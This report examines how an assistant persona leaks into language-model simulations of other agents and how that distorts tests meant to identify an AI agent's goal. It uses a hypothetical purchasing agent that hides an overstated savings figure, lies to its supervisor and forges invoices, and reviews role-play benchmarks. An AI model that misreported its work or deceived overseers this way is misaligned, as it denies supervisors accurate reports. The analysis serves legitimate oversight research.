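# Leakage of the assistant persona into language-model simulations of other goals

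## How a language model is used to simulate an agent with a given goal

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. If a researcher asks a model to continue a text as a certain person or machine would, the continuation can serve as a prediction of what that person or machine would do. Researchers use models this way to simulate customers, survey respondents, fictional characters and other AI systems. However, most models available to them have been further trained to act by default as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The assistant's habits can carry over into the role the researcher assigned, which biases the prediction toward what the assistant would do.

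In a hypothetical case, a company has trained an AI agent to do the purchasing for a warehouse, and an observer wants to know the agent's goal. The observer considers two possible goals: keeping the company's costs down (goal A) and getting good marks on the monthly report that the agent's supervisor reads (goal B). Nearly everything the agent has done so far fits both, since cheap purchases lead to good reports. So the observer prompts a language model to act as an agent with each goal separately, and runs both simulations through a range of situations, looking for one where they act differently.

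In one simulated situation, the agent discovers that last month's report overstated the savings, and nobody else has noticed. With goal A, the simulated agent corrects the figure in 90 of 100 runs, because later purchases depend on it. With goal B, it does so in 15 of 100. The observer then stages the same situation for the real agent. If the real agent keeps quiet, the odds of goal B over goal A increase by a factor of 8.5 (0.85 / 0.10), provided the simulations are right.

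A and B are *candidate goals*, meaning goals that might explain what the agent does. The staged situation is a *goal-discriminating test*, which the observer chose because agents with different candidate goals should act differently in it. The *simulator* is the language model, which is prompted to act as another agent so that its output predicts that agent's behaviour.

### Why not compute the behaviour directly?

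Such tests were needed before language models existed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score that represents the goal, from behaviour, and its basic problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model has to guess which arrangement of blocks an agent is building. Given only the information that the agent had picked up one block from the table, the model in one run reasonably rated all the candidate goals equally likely.

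*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has the observer choose the environments in which to watch the agent, so that the observations rule out as many reward functions as possible. Watching an agent can take a lot of resources, so the choice matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how informative an environment is by how sharply the agent's best behaviour changes when the reward changes slightly. If changing the reward in some direction has no effect on that behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal that part of the reward. Their algorithm tries each environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then selects whichever environment it predicts will be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the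 methods they compared it with.

How does one work out in advance where one will learn most? Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the expected information gain. For a test situation $\xi$, candidate rewards $r$ and possible courses of action $\tau$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,\xi}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,\xi)-\log p(\tau\mid\xi)\big].$$

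We draw a reward from our current beliefs, draw a course of action that an agent with that reward would take, and measure how much more likely this action is under that reward than on average over all the rewards we still consider possible. We then average the result over many draws. For the warehouse, with goals A and B equally likely beforehand, the overstated report gives about 0.46 bits, and a test that separated the two goals perfectly would give one bit.

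Unpredictability alone is not an adequate substitute. Bajgar and colleagues also tried an older rule that selects the situation where the agent's actions are most uncertain, using a small grid that included a "jail" no agent could leave. An agent in jail acts at random whatever its reward, so the rule selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations from there gave no information about the reward.

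The term $p(\tau\mid r,\xi)$, the behaviour that each reward implies, is hard to compute in general. A computer can calculate it on a six-by-six grid, but Bajgar and colleagues note that even there, the computation needed by the straightforward method grows quickly with the number of states. For an agent that reads email, negotiates with suppliers and writes reports, nobody can list the states. A language model can estimate the behaviour without such a list. *AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring mental states, gives a model an agent's goal and belief and asks whether a given action is likely or unlikely. Its prompt includes a rule for agents whose goal is to hinder others. The warehouse observer instead has the model act and counts what it does.

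Even if a language model simulated an agent perfectly, with no leakage from the assistant persona, it could still be hard to identify the agent's goal from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal only under strong assumptions: the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximises its reward, and it carries its goal over perfectly into new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

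### A model that can play many parts

Developers first train a network on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a *base model*. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that to predict text well, a model must infer something about whoever wrote it, including their beliefs, desires and intentions. This would help explain why a text predictor can simulate an agent with a given goal.

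In a toy demonstration, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each written by one of three types of author and none labeled with the author's type. A-types believe one set of statements, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Of the new articles the network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type. A linear classifier could identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Although the network as a whole did not have a coherent set of beliefs, it could produce the text of an author who did.

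Real text is much messier than this, and Andreas claims only that current models sometimes form partial representations of this kind. But these representations are why a prompt that describes a goal can work. The description is evidence about the author or character, and the model continues the text accordingly.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same capacity as role-play. On their account, the model keeps a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on, without ever settling on one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object but hasn't chosen one. If you regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. They describe a base model as "role-play all the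 way down", meaning that it has no true voice beneath the characters it plays.

One example from Shanahan and colleagues is nearly a goal-discriminating test. A base model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A person who poses as each buyer in turn can detect the lies, because an honest dealer would give both the same figures. The test works only if the simulated dealer lies, and Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind. They say it is unclear how further training affects their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

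### The assistant as one character among many

That further training is called *post-training*. Developers give the base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. The resulting character, which users interact with by default, is called the *assistant persona*.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extend the role-play view to post-trained models. They hold that a model first learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems, and that post-training then refines its representation of one of them, the Assistant. The model can still simulate the others. Each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and it makes the Assistant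 a little more like that character. Post-training can also teach skills that no character in the pretraining text had, such as how to operate a particular company's software tools.

Marks and colleagues base part of their case on odd results from narrow training. When researchers train a model to slip security holes into code that users asked for, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the model's whole character. Critics replied that the theory could also have explained a model that stayed pleasant, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers. The objection has some force, though the result holds up better when the inserted flaws look deliberate, and how deliberate they look is in dispute.

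How well a post-trained model simulates other agents depends on how well post-training preserves characters other than the Assistant. If it changed only the Assistant, a user could ask for a ruthless negotiator and get the same one the base model would have produced. Marks and colleagues report that text outside the Assistant's turns mostly resembles a base model's output, but with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the outcome the Assistant would like when it continues a user's own words about a coin flip. And when the input is a plain document, with no dialogue, that begins to give instructions for making anthrax, the model changes the subject every time.

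Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. One, "persona leakage", is that post-training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the model produces, perhaps in every character it plays. Another is that the model itself has taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, and a third is that it has learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. They don't think the observations are enough to tell which explanation is right. The warehouse observer doesn't need to know either, at least at first, because under any of them a simulated agent may resemble the Assistant more than its goal warrants.

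### Leakage and the forms it takes

*Leakage* is the influence of the assistant persona's own dispositions on the behaviour of a simulated agent. It comes in several forms. Most of these examples go back to the invented warehouse, where agent A wants low costs and agent B wants good marks:

- *Open refusal:* asked for agent B's next move, the model replies that it can't help anyone mislead a supervisor.
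- *Sanitization:* agent B leaves the wrong figure alone but never invents a new one, though inventing figures would earn it better marks.
- *Unwanted honesty or disclosure:* a new colleague asks agent B what it is working towards, and it explains that it is after good marks.
- *Excess cooperation:* a simulated customer goes on patiently rephrasing a request to a useless chatbot long after a real customer would have left.
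- *Homogenization:* agents A and B both correct the figure, and apologise in nearly the same words.

A language model simulating a customer can be too patient. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "assistant bias" for the tendency of simulated users to cooperate and keep pursuing the task, where real users get confused, lose trust and give up. Developers who test a product on such users will credit it with successes it would not have with real ones. Simulations can also be sanitized, as *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training suppresses convincing portrayals of villains. Both findings concern simulated people and fictional characters, so applying them to an AI agent with a candidate goal requires an inference.

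Sanitization covers anything that makes an agent milder, more honest or more cooperative than its goal implies, so it includes disclosure and excess cooperation. Those two have their own names because they spoil different tests. Disclosure, for example, ruins any test of whether an agent hides something. Homogenization is a loss of difference between agents, so nobody can spot it by reading one simulation. Sanitized runs are harder to detect than open refusals because they look like any other data. An observer can see a refusal, discard the run and perhaps switch to a helpful-only model, one whose training leaves out refusals.

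People who deploy an assistant want nearly all of these dispositions. A purchasing agent should admit to a wrong figure, for example, and a model that declines to plan a deception is usually right to do so. The dispositions cause errors only when somebody reads the output as a prediction about another agent, which may not share them.

### Bad simulations that have nothing to do with leakage

A simulation can also fail because the model doesn't know how such an agent would behave. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup plays a well-informed assistant and names France as the reigning champions. The assistant persona's values did not cause this mistake. Such ignorance is especially likely when the model simulates candidate goals for AI systems, because few texts describe what an agent that cares only about its marks would do.

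The model may also be able to describe what the agent would do but lack the skill to do it. For example, it can describe a chess grandmaster as a player who finds the winning move, but to simulate one it has to find that move itself. In the grid-world experiments of Arghal and colleagues, a language model always had the goal of reaching a marked square, but it chose the right step less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every wrong step as a sign of a different goal.

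In principle, ignorance, lack of skill and leakage cause different patterns of error. Ignorance should cause the most error with unfamiliar agents, and lack of skill with difficult tasks, whether the goal is kind or cruel. Leakage shifts the simulation towards what the Assistant would do, so it should cause the most error where that conflicts with the goal. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) allows a similar comparison for fictional characters. Its known characters come from fan-written wiki pages, its unknown ones were invented by a language model, and it treats faithfulness to immoral characters as a separate matter.

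If agent B reveals its secret, it can be hard to tell why from a single run. The assistant persona's honesty may have leaked into the simulation, or the model may be bad at keeping secrets over a long conversation. One way to check is to give the same model a secret with no moral weight, such as a surprise party or a hand of cards. If it keeps that secret over a conversation of the same length, lack of skill becomes a much weaker explanation.

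## Theory: what leakage does to the predicted difference between two goals

Suppose the simulator knows how an agent with each candidate goal would behave and can act it out, so leakage is its only fault. If the assistant persona leaks equally across tests and goals, it draws the two predicted behaviours together and makes a test meant to tell the goals apart look weaker than it is. If it leaks more in some tests than in others, or more under one goal than under the other, the observer may pick the wrong test or find a difference between the goals where there is none.

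### What a test is worth

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it adds to the experimenter's knowledge. He had in mind experiments that people run to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. His measure represents what the experimenter already believes as a probability distribution and uses Shannon's entropy to measure the uncertainty in it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none.

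The expected information gain that Bajgar and colleagues use to choose environments is Lindley's measure. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, show that it equals the average amount by which the outcome reduces our uncertainty about the unknown. With only a few candidates, it is easiest to compute as a difference between two entropies, the form given in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), on designing experiments with help from a language model. For candidate goals $g$ and outcome $x$ it is

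$$I = H(x) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[H(x\mid g)\big].$$

The first term is our total uncertainty about what the agent will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew its goal, which can't help us tell the goals apart. Because we subtract the second term, a jail where every agent acts at random has a value of zero.

Take a test in which the agent has an opportunity to do something harmful. It does so with probability 0.9 if it has goal A and 0.1 if it has goal B, and we think the goals equally likely. Before the test, the outcome is a fair coin toss to us, with an entropy of one bit. If we knew the goal, 0.47 bits would remain. The test is therefore worth about 0.53 bits.

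An agent's behaviour can depend on things besides its goal, such as how cautious it is. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the information from an experiment into a part about which family of models is right and a part about the parameters within each family, and selects experiments by the sum of the two. An observer who wants to learn only the agent's goal should count only the information about the goal. Otherwise, a test that mostly reveals how cautious the agent is could get a high score.

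Scientists with several rival models of one process had this problem long before language models. The basic rule is to run the next experiment where the models' predictions differ most, which *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) traces to Hunter and Reiner in 1965. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, developed a procedure for choosing, after each experiment, the conditions that would discriminate best in the next one. According to Olofsson and colleagues, Box and Hill objected that the older rule didn't account for noise or the experimenter's confidence in each prediction, and used the change in entropy instead. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov instead treated one model as fixed and chose the experiment in which its rival would fit worst, as *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) explains. The entropy measure suits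 the warehouse observer better, because the observer has no good reason to treat either goal as the true one.

In *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, Hainy, Price and colleagues (2018) choose between experiments using only simulations. For each experiment, they simulate many outcomes under each model and train a classifier to guess which model produced each outcome. They prefer the experiment with the lowest error rate. For two equally likely goals, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two goals' probabilities over all possible outcomes. When the outcome is whether the agent commits a certain act, TV is the gap between the probabilities of the act under the two goals. In the example this gap is 0.8, so the best possible classifier is wrong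 10% of the time.

### Leakage as a mixture

A simple model of leakage supposes that on each run, the simulator behaves as the assistant would with probability λ, and as the goal implies the rest of the time:

$$q = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, r.$$

Here $p$ is the behaviour the goal implies, $r$ is the assistant's default behaviour in the same situation, $q$ is what the observer sees in the simulation, and λ is the *leakage weight*. The model is an illustration made for this report, and all its numbers are invented.

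Let λ and $r$ be the same for both goals. When we subtract one simulated distribution from the other, the assistant's contribution cancels:

$$q_A - q_B = (1-\lambda)(p_A - p_B), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(q_A,q_B) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_A,p_B).$$

So the separation shrinks by exactly $1-\lambda$.

Leakage reduces the information about the goal from $I$ to at most $(1-\lambda)I$. Suppose an observer were told which runs came from the assistant's default. They would ignore those runs, which have nothing to do with the goal, and get the full information from the others, for an average of $(1-\lambda)I$. The real observer isn't told which runs are which, so they can't do better than this. *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) uses essentially this argument, with an "erasure" symbol marking the default runs, to prove the same bound for a family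 of measures of the difference between two distributions.

The bound is often loose. If the assistant's default is a fair coin toss and the two goals' probabilities are symmetric around one half, a result in the same work implies that at most a fraction $(1-\lambda)^2$ of the information remains. With λ = 0.6, that is at most 16%, while the general bound allows 40%.

Suppose the assistant's default probability of the harmful act is 0.05 and λ is 0.6. The simulated probability under goal A is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

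| | True behaviour | Simulated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the act under goal A | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Probability of the act under goal B | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Gap between the goals | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Error rate of the best guess | 10% | 34% |
| Expected information | 0.53 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Probability of A if the agent commits the act | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Probability of A if it does not | 0.10 | 0.40 |

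Leakage shrinks the predicted gap to two fifths of its true size and the predicted information to about one fifth. An observer who runs only tests with a predicted yield of at least 0.2 bits would skip this one, though its true yield is more than twice that.

### What the observer concludes from the result

Leakage also affects what the observer infers from the real agent's behaviour. If the agent commits the act, the observer's probability for goal A rises from 0.50 to 0.85, close to the correct 0.90. If the agent doesn't commit it, the probability should fall to 0.10 but falls only to about 0.40.

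This asymmetry arises because the assistant hardly ever commits the act. Leakage therefore lowers the probability of the act by a similar factor under both goals, and the ratio between the two probabilities changes little. If the assistant never committed the act, the simulated probabilities would be 0.36 and 0.04, and the ratio would still be nine to one. But leakage makes restraint common under goal A too, so restraint becomes weak evidence against A. When the assistant is well behaved, leakage mainly weakens the evidence that the real agent's *good* behaviour would provide, which matters to an observer who hopes to clear an agent of suspicion.

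Repeating the test helps, but how much depends on which goal the agent has. Evidence for the agent's actual goal, measured as the average change in log odds per test, builds up at about 86% of the proper rate if that goal is A, but at only 12% if it is B.

Leakage can lead the observer to the wrong goal even when it is the same for both goals and the observer runs many tests. If an agent with goal B commits the act with probability 0.30 instead of 0.10, and nothing else changes, the simulated probability is now 0.15 under B and still 0.39 under A. Suppose the observer tests a real agent with goal B 100 times, and it commits the act 30 times. This is closer to the 39 that the simulation predicts for A than to the 15 it predicts for B. If the observer treats the simulated probabilities as the true ones, the odds are about 230 to 1 in favour of A. With the true probabilities, they would have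 been overwhelmingly in favour of B. Leakage makes both simulated agents milder than the real ones, so a real agent with the milder goal can look like a simulated agent with the harsher one.

Olofsson and colleagues describe a safeguard, from work by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti, that checks whether the predictions fit the data and discards any model that fits too badly, even if none is left. In this case it would discard the true goal, because 30 is more than four standard deviations from the 15 predicted for that goal but less than two from the 39 predicted for the other. It would work better in the original example. A real agent with goal A would commit the act about 90 times in 100, which is ten standard deviations from the predicted 39, so the observer would know that something was wrong with the simulator.

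### Leakage that varies between tests

An observer who only wants to choose the best test may not need accurate predictions. Hainy and colleagues point out that a classifier can underestimate the error rate of every experiment without changing which one is chosen, as long as it still ranks them correctly. Likewise, if λ is the same in every test, leakage shrinks every predicted gap by the same proportion, and the test with the largest true gap still has the largest predicted gap.

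The ranking of tests by information is less reliable, because the information lost to leakage also depends on what the assistant does by default. The test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 keeps 0.11 bits when the default is 0.05, but only 0.08 bits when the default is 0.5. A test that is slightly less informative without leakage could therefore rank above it if its default is more favourable.

The larger danger is that λ itself varies. In one hypothetical test, the warehouse agent could forge an invoice, and in another it could round a savings figure up. The true gap between the goals is 0.8 for the forgery and 0.4 for the rounding. Developers train assistants hard against serious wrongdoing, so it is plausible, though still an assumption, that leakage would be stronger for the forgery. Let λ be 0.8 there and 0.2 for the rounding. The simulated gaps are then

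$$0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 0.4 = 0.32,$$

so the order is reversed. The observer stages the rounding test, where even someone who knew the true probabilities would guess wrong 30% of the time, and drops the forgery test, where they would guess wrong 10% of the time.

Statisticians call the general problem misspecification, meaning that no setting of the assumed model matches the real process. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that expected information gain can then favour experiments that look very informative under the assumed model but aren't. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that methods of this kind use the model twice, to select the data and to draw conclusions from them, so a wrong model harms both steps. The warehouse observer likewise uses the same simulations to choose the test and to supply the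 probabilities for interpreting its result.

*Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) addresses the first of these by running preliminary experiments with several designs and calculating the information gained from real measurements. This would be a sensible precaution where tests are harmless and take few resources, but it is less useful when the observer can run a test only once before the agent realizes it is being tested.

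### Leakage that varies between goals

If λ differs between the two goals, the assistant's contribution no longer cancels. Take a situation in which both goals imply the same probability $p$ of some act. The simulated gap is then

$$q_B - q_A = (\lambda_B-\lambda_A)(r-p),$$

which comes entirely from leakage.

Suppose a new colleague asks the purchasing agent what its targets are. The real agent would answer frankly half the time, whether it wants low costs (goal A) or good marks (goal B), while the assistant would do so 95% of the time. The simulator reproduces the agent with goal A accurately (λ = 0). But wanting good marks sounds a little disreputable, so its simulation of the agent with goal B mostly follows the assistant's habits (λ = 0.8). In simulation, the agent with goal A answers frankly with probability 0.50 and the agent with goal B with probability 0.86.

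This test can't distinguish the two goals, but in simulation its expected information is 0.11 bits. That is the same as the simulated figure for the harmful act in the table, whose true value is 0.53 bits, so an observer comparing the two tests in simulation would have no reason to prefer the informative one. The error is more serious when the observer draws conclusions from the test. If the observer asks the real agent ten times and it answers frankly five times, as we would expect under either goal, the simulated probabilities give odds of about 39 to 1 for goal A. Each frank answer also counts as evidence for goal B, the less reputable of the two, because the simulator made the agent with that goal more honest.

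Uneven leakage can also hide a real difference completely. If the true probabilities of a harmful act are 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, the default is 0.05, and only the simulation of A leaks, with λ = 0.8, both simulated probabilities are 0.20. If λ were any higher, A would look safer than B.

The extreme case is a simulator that refuses only one role. Suppose it plays the agent with goal A normally and always declines to play the agent with goal B. If the observer counts a refusal as an outcome, the gap is 1 and the information is a full bit in every test, including one about which colour of folder to use. Discarding the refusals avoids this, but it can introduce another bias if the simulator refuses only some of the runs. Suppose an agent would falsify a report in 90 of 100 runs, and the simulator refuses to continue in 80 of those 90. Discarding the refusals leaves 20 runs, and the agent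 falsifies the report in 10 of them. The estimated probability of falsification is then 0.50, while the true probability is 0.90.

The observer could trust the simulations less, and Abdulsamad and colleagues work out a principled way to do this. They assume that the real process may lie anywhere within a set distance of the experimenter's model, and they choose the experiment with the best worst-case result. The matching rule for drawing conclusions raises each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which discounts the evidence. With α = 0.5, the spurious odds of 39 to 1 in the frankness test fall to about 6 to 1. However, the same discount worsens the error with the harmful act. After the agent refrains from the act, the probability of A rises from 0.40 to 0.45, when the correct value is 0.10. A uniform discount helps when the simulator exaggerates the difference between two goals but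 hurts when it hides a difference, and the observer often won't know which is happening.

### Where the mixture model fails

The mixture changes how often a simulated agent does things, but leakage may also change what kind of thing it does. In a mixture, an act can't be more common in the simulation than it is under the goal or in the assistant's default, whichever is higher. A simulator that replaces an agent's deceit with open aggression breaks this rule if neither the real agent nor the assistant would be aggressive, so no value of λ describes the simulation. An observer who counts only lies would miss the problem, because some value of λ would fit the lower-than-expected number of lies.

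The mixture also treats each run as produced wholly by the goal or wholly by the assistant. A simulated agent that falsifies the report and then admits it in a footnote is showing some of each. The assumption becomes less plausible as runs get longer. If a deception takes ten steps, and each step has a 10% chance of being spoiled by the assistant's honesty, the deception stays intact in only 35% of runs. A leakage weight that looked tolerable at 0.1 on single questions has become 0.65 for the whole test, so an observer shouldn't apply an estimate of λ from short prompts to long simulations.

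Even for a single act, averaging is only one way to combine two sets of probabilities. One could multiply them instead, so that

$$q \propto p^{\,1-\lambda}\, r^{\,\lambda}.$$

With the numbers from the table, the simulated probabilities of the harmful act would be 0.292 and 0.066, and the gap would be about 0.23 instead of 0.32. The two versions differ most for acts that the assistant would never commit. Averaging makes such acts rarer but keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the two goals, while multiplying removes them from the simulation, however likely they are under the simulated goal. An observer who knew λ and $r$ could calculate the true probabilities from the averaged ones, but not after multiplying had reduced them to zero.

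## Role-play experiments with characters of differing morality

The previous section used invented leakage weights. To measure how strong leakage is, a researcher needs an agent to simulate and an independent record of how that agent behaves, and novels provide both. If the assistant persona leaks into fictional characters, a model should play kind characters better than cruel or deceitful ones, and several experiments have found that it does. It is harder to establish whether safety training causes the difference. All of these experiments use fictional people rather than AI agents with candidate goals.

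### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

Researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University built one such test, the Moral RolePlay benchmark, and reported it in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took scenes from books and had a language model sort the characters into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, people who are flawed but good, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon who set out to harm others. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection, so the researchers drew 200 characters from each level for a balanced test of 800.

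Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to play the character as "an expert actor". The instruction marks the villainy as a performance, so it doubles as a first attempt to keep leakage out. A language model acting as judge then listed every departure from the character and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T,$$

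where $D$ is the sum of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra chances to go wrong in a longer dialogue.

| Characters | All models | "You are playing the role of" | "You are the character of" | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
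| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Scores fall at every step, but nearly three quarters of the fall comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. A drop there is more worrying for goal-discriminating tests, because a candidate goal for an AI agent is more likely to be self-serving, like the purchasing agent's desire for good marks, than malicious.

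The total gap between paragons and villains is 0.59. Under the formula, each extra point of deductions lowers the score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if it also raises the largest deduction. For dialogues of equal length, the average villain therefore receives about one more point of deductions than the average paragon, a consistent but modest difference.

The other columns of the table show two attempted remedies. Telling the model that it *is* the character, rather than that it is playing the character, made almost no difference. Both versions give the model a role, so this doesn't show how much an actor's framing helps compared with no role at all. Letting the model reason in writing before it answers didn't help on average either, but the effect varied between models. With reasoning on, the villain score rose from 2.71 to 2.82 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and fell from 2.69 to 2.55 for GLM-4.5.

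The researchers also compared the villain scores with rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth in Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first in Arena but ranked 14th of 18 at playing villains. The researchers take this as a sign that villain role-play suffers most in the most heavily safety-trained models, and they single out the Claude family.

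The researchers' figures support this only weakly. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 were in the bottom two places of the ranking. Among the seven models run both with and without reasoning, the drop from paragons to villains ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for the two Claude models and from 0.46 to 0.75 for the other five. The ranking also includes no measure of how much safety training each model had.

### A scheme that became a shouting match

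In one of the benchmark's scenes, Maeve, a cunning and deceitful queen, meets Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king, outside his tower, which she wants to enter. In the original story, she takes on the shapes of other women and tries to seduce him, but he turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange in which Maeve smiles, hints at a memory of home and probes for weakness, while Erawan deflects. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote a quarrel in which Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool and gives away the location of a key, and he resorts to shoving, grabbing and threatening to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 4 points from each of GLM-4.6's characters and 8 from each of Claude's. Before the bonus for turns, GLM-4.6's characters scored 2.6 each, Claude's Maeve 0.5 and its Erawan 0.6.

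Claude's version is not mild. The researchers suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, so a model asked to play a schemer plays a bully instead. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it matters a great deal for anyone testing for deceptive goals.

Suppose a supervisor questions a figure in the warehouse report. Agent A, which wants low costs, calmly gives a true explanation. Agent B, which wants good marks, calmly gives a false one. The observer can't check the explanations and records only whether the agent stays calm or becomes hostile. If leakage only made the simulated agent B more honest, both simulated agents would stay calm, and the observer would correctly conclude that this test can't tell them apart. But if the simulator turned 60% of agent B's lies into hostile outbursts, it would predict calm from agent B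 in only 40% of runs, and each calm answer from the real agent would count 2.5 to 1 in favour of goal A. After five calm lies, the evidence would favour goal A by nearly 100 to 1.

One scene, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, can't show how often models make this substitution. Their list of the worst-played villains also fits the idea imperfectly. The top two, John Beecham from *The Alienist* and Rat from *The Way of Shadows*, both have "violent" among their traits. Four of the top five are manipulative, but only one is labelled deceitful.

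### Is safety training the cause?

*Too Good to be Bad* attributes the poor portrayals of villains to safety training, based largely on a breakdown of penalties by character trait. Hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains received some of the highest average penalties. These traits are close to the opposite of those developers train an assistant to have.

Other figures in the breakdown weaken the argument. The average penalty is 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones, a modest difference. "Loyal" has a penalty of 3.43 among paragons and 3.74 among villains, higher than "deceitful", and it is hard to see why safety training would make a model bad at loyalty. Cruel villains have a penalty of only 3.33. Each character has several traits, so the penalty for a loyal or deceitful villain may come from something else about him. The samples are also small, with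 23 loyal villains and 26 deceitful ones.

A larger problem is that every model in the study had already been trained as an assistant. The researchers didn't test a base model, a helpful-only model or a refusal-ablated model, so they couldn't separate the effect of safety training from other reasons villains might score badly. Villains may be harder to write, because a good scheme has to be clever as well as wicked. They may also be harder to judge, particularly when the judge is a language model.

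A 2026 replication, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, rules out some of these alternatives. It tested five openly available models on profiles of 106 moral and 105 immoral characters, with similar lengths and numbers of facts. Every model scored lower on the immoral characters, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in an interview test scored out of five. In scenes with several characters, where average scores ran from about 19 to 45, the gap was 5.9 to 9.2 points. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference.

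The researchers then rewrote moral profiles to make the same characters immoral. Scores in the group scenes fell by 22 points with one model and 20 with another, while the opposite rewrite raised them by at most 3.5. This suggests that the moral content of the profile affects the score, not just which characters are immoral. However, the fall is more than twice the usual gap between moral and immoral characters, so the rewriting may also have damaged the profiles in another way, perhaps by creating characters who no longer fit the scene.

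Changing a single part of the profile, such as the character's goal, had about half the effect of rewriting the whole profile. Performance also fell most steeply on goals and moral outlook as a scene included more immoral characters, while it held up well on traits such as extraversion. This is discouraging for simulating candidate goals, because those simulations depend on the model following the goal in the description.

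The same work comes closest to a causal test by comparing copies of OLMo 3.1 that its developers published from successive stages of post-training. After the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, portrayals of immoral characters scored 2.44 points lower for faithfulness than those of moral characters, a gap that could be due to chance. After the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of replies to favour the preferred one, the gap was 9.66 points. Scores for moral characters had risen slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67, while scores for immoral characters had fallen from 13.44 to 7.01.

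This is good evidence that part of post-training makes a model worse at playing immoral characters. But it comes from one model family, and preference training rewards many things besides harmlessness, such as a pleasant tone. The earlier copy was already an assistant, so the comparison doesn't show how well the base model would have done. The researchers also note that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be hard to portray regardless of training. Comparing a safety-trained model with a helpful-only version of itself would better isolate the effect of harmlessness.

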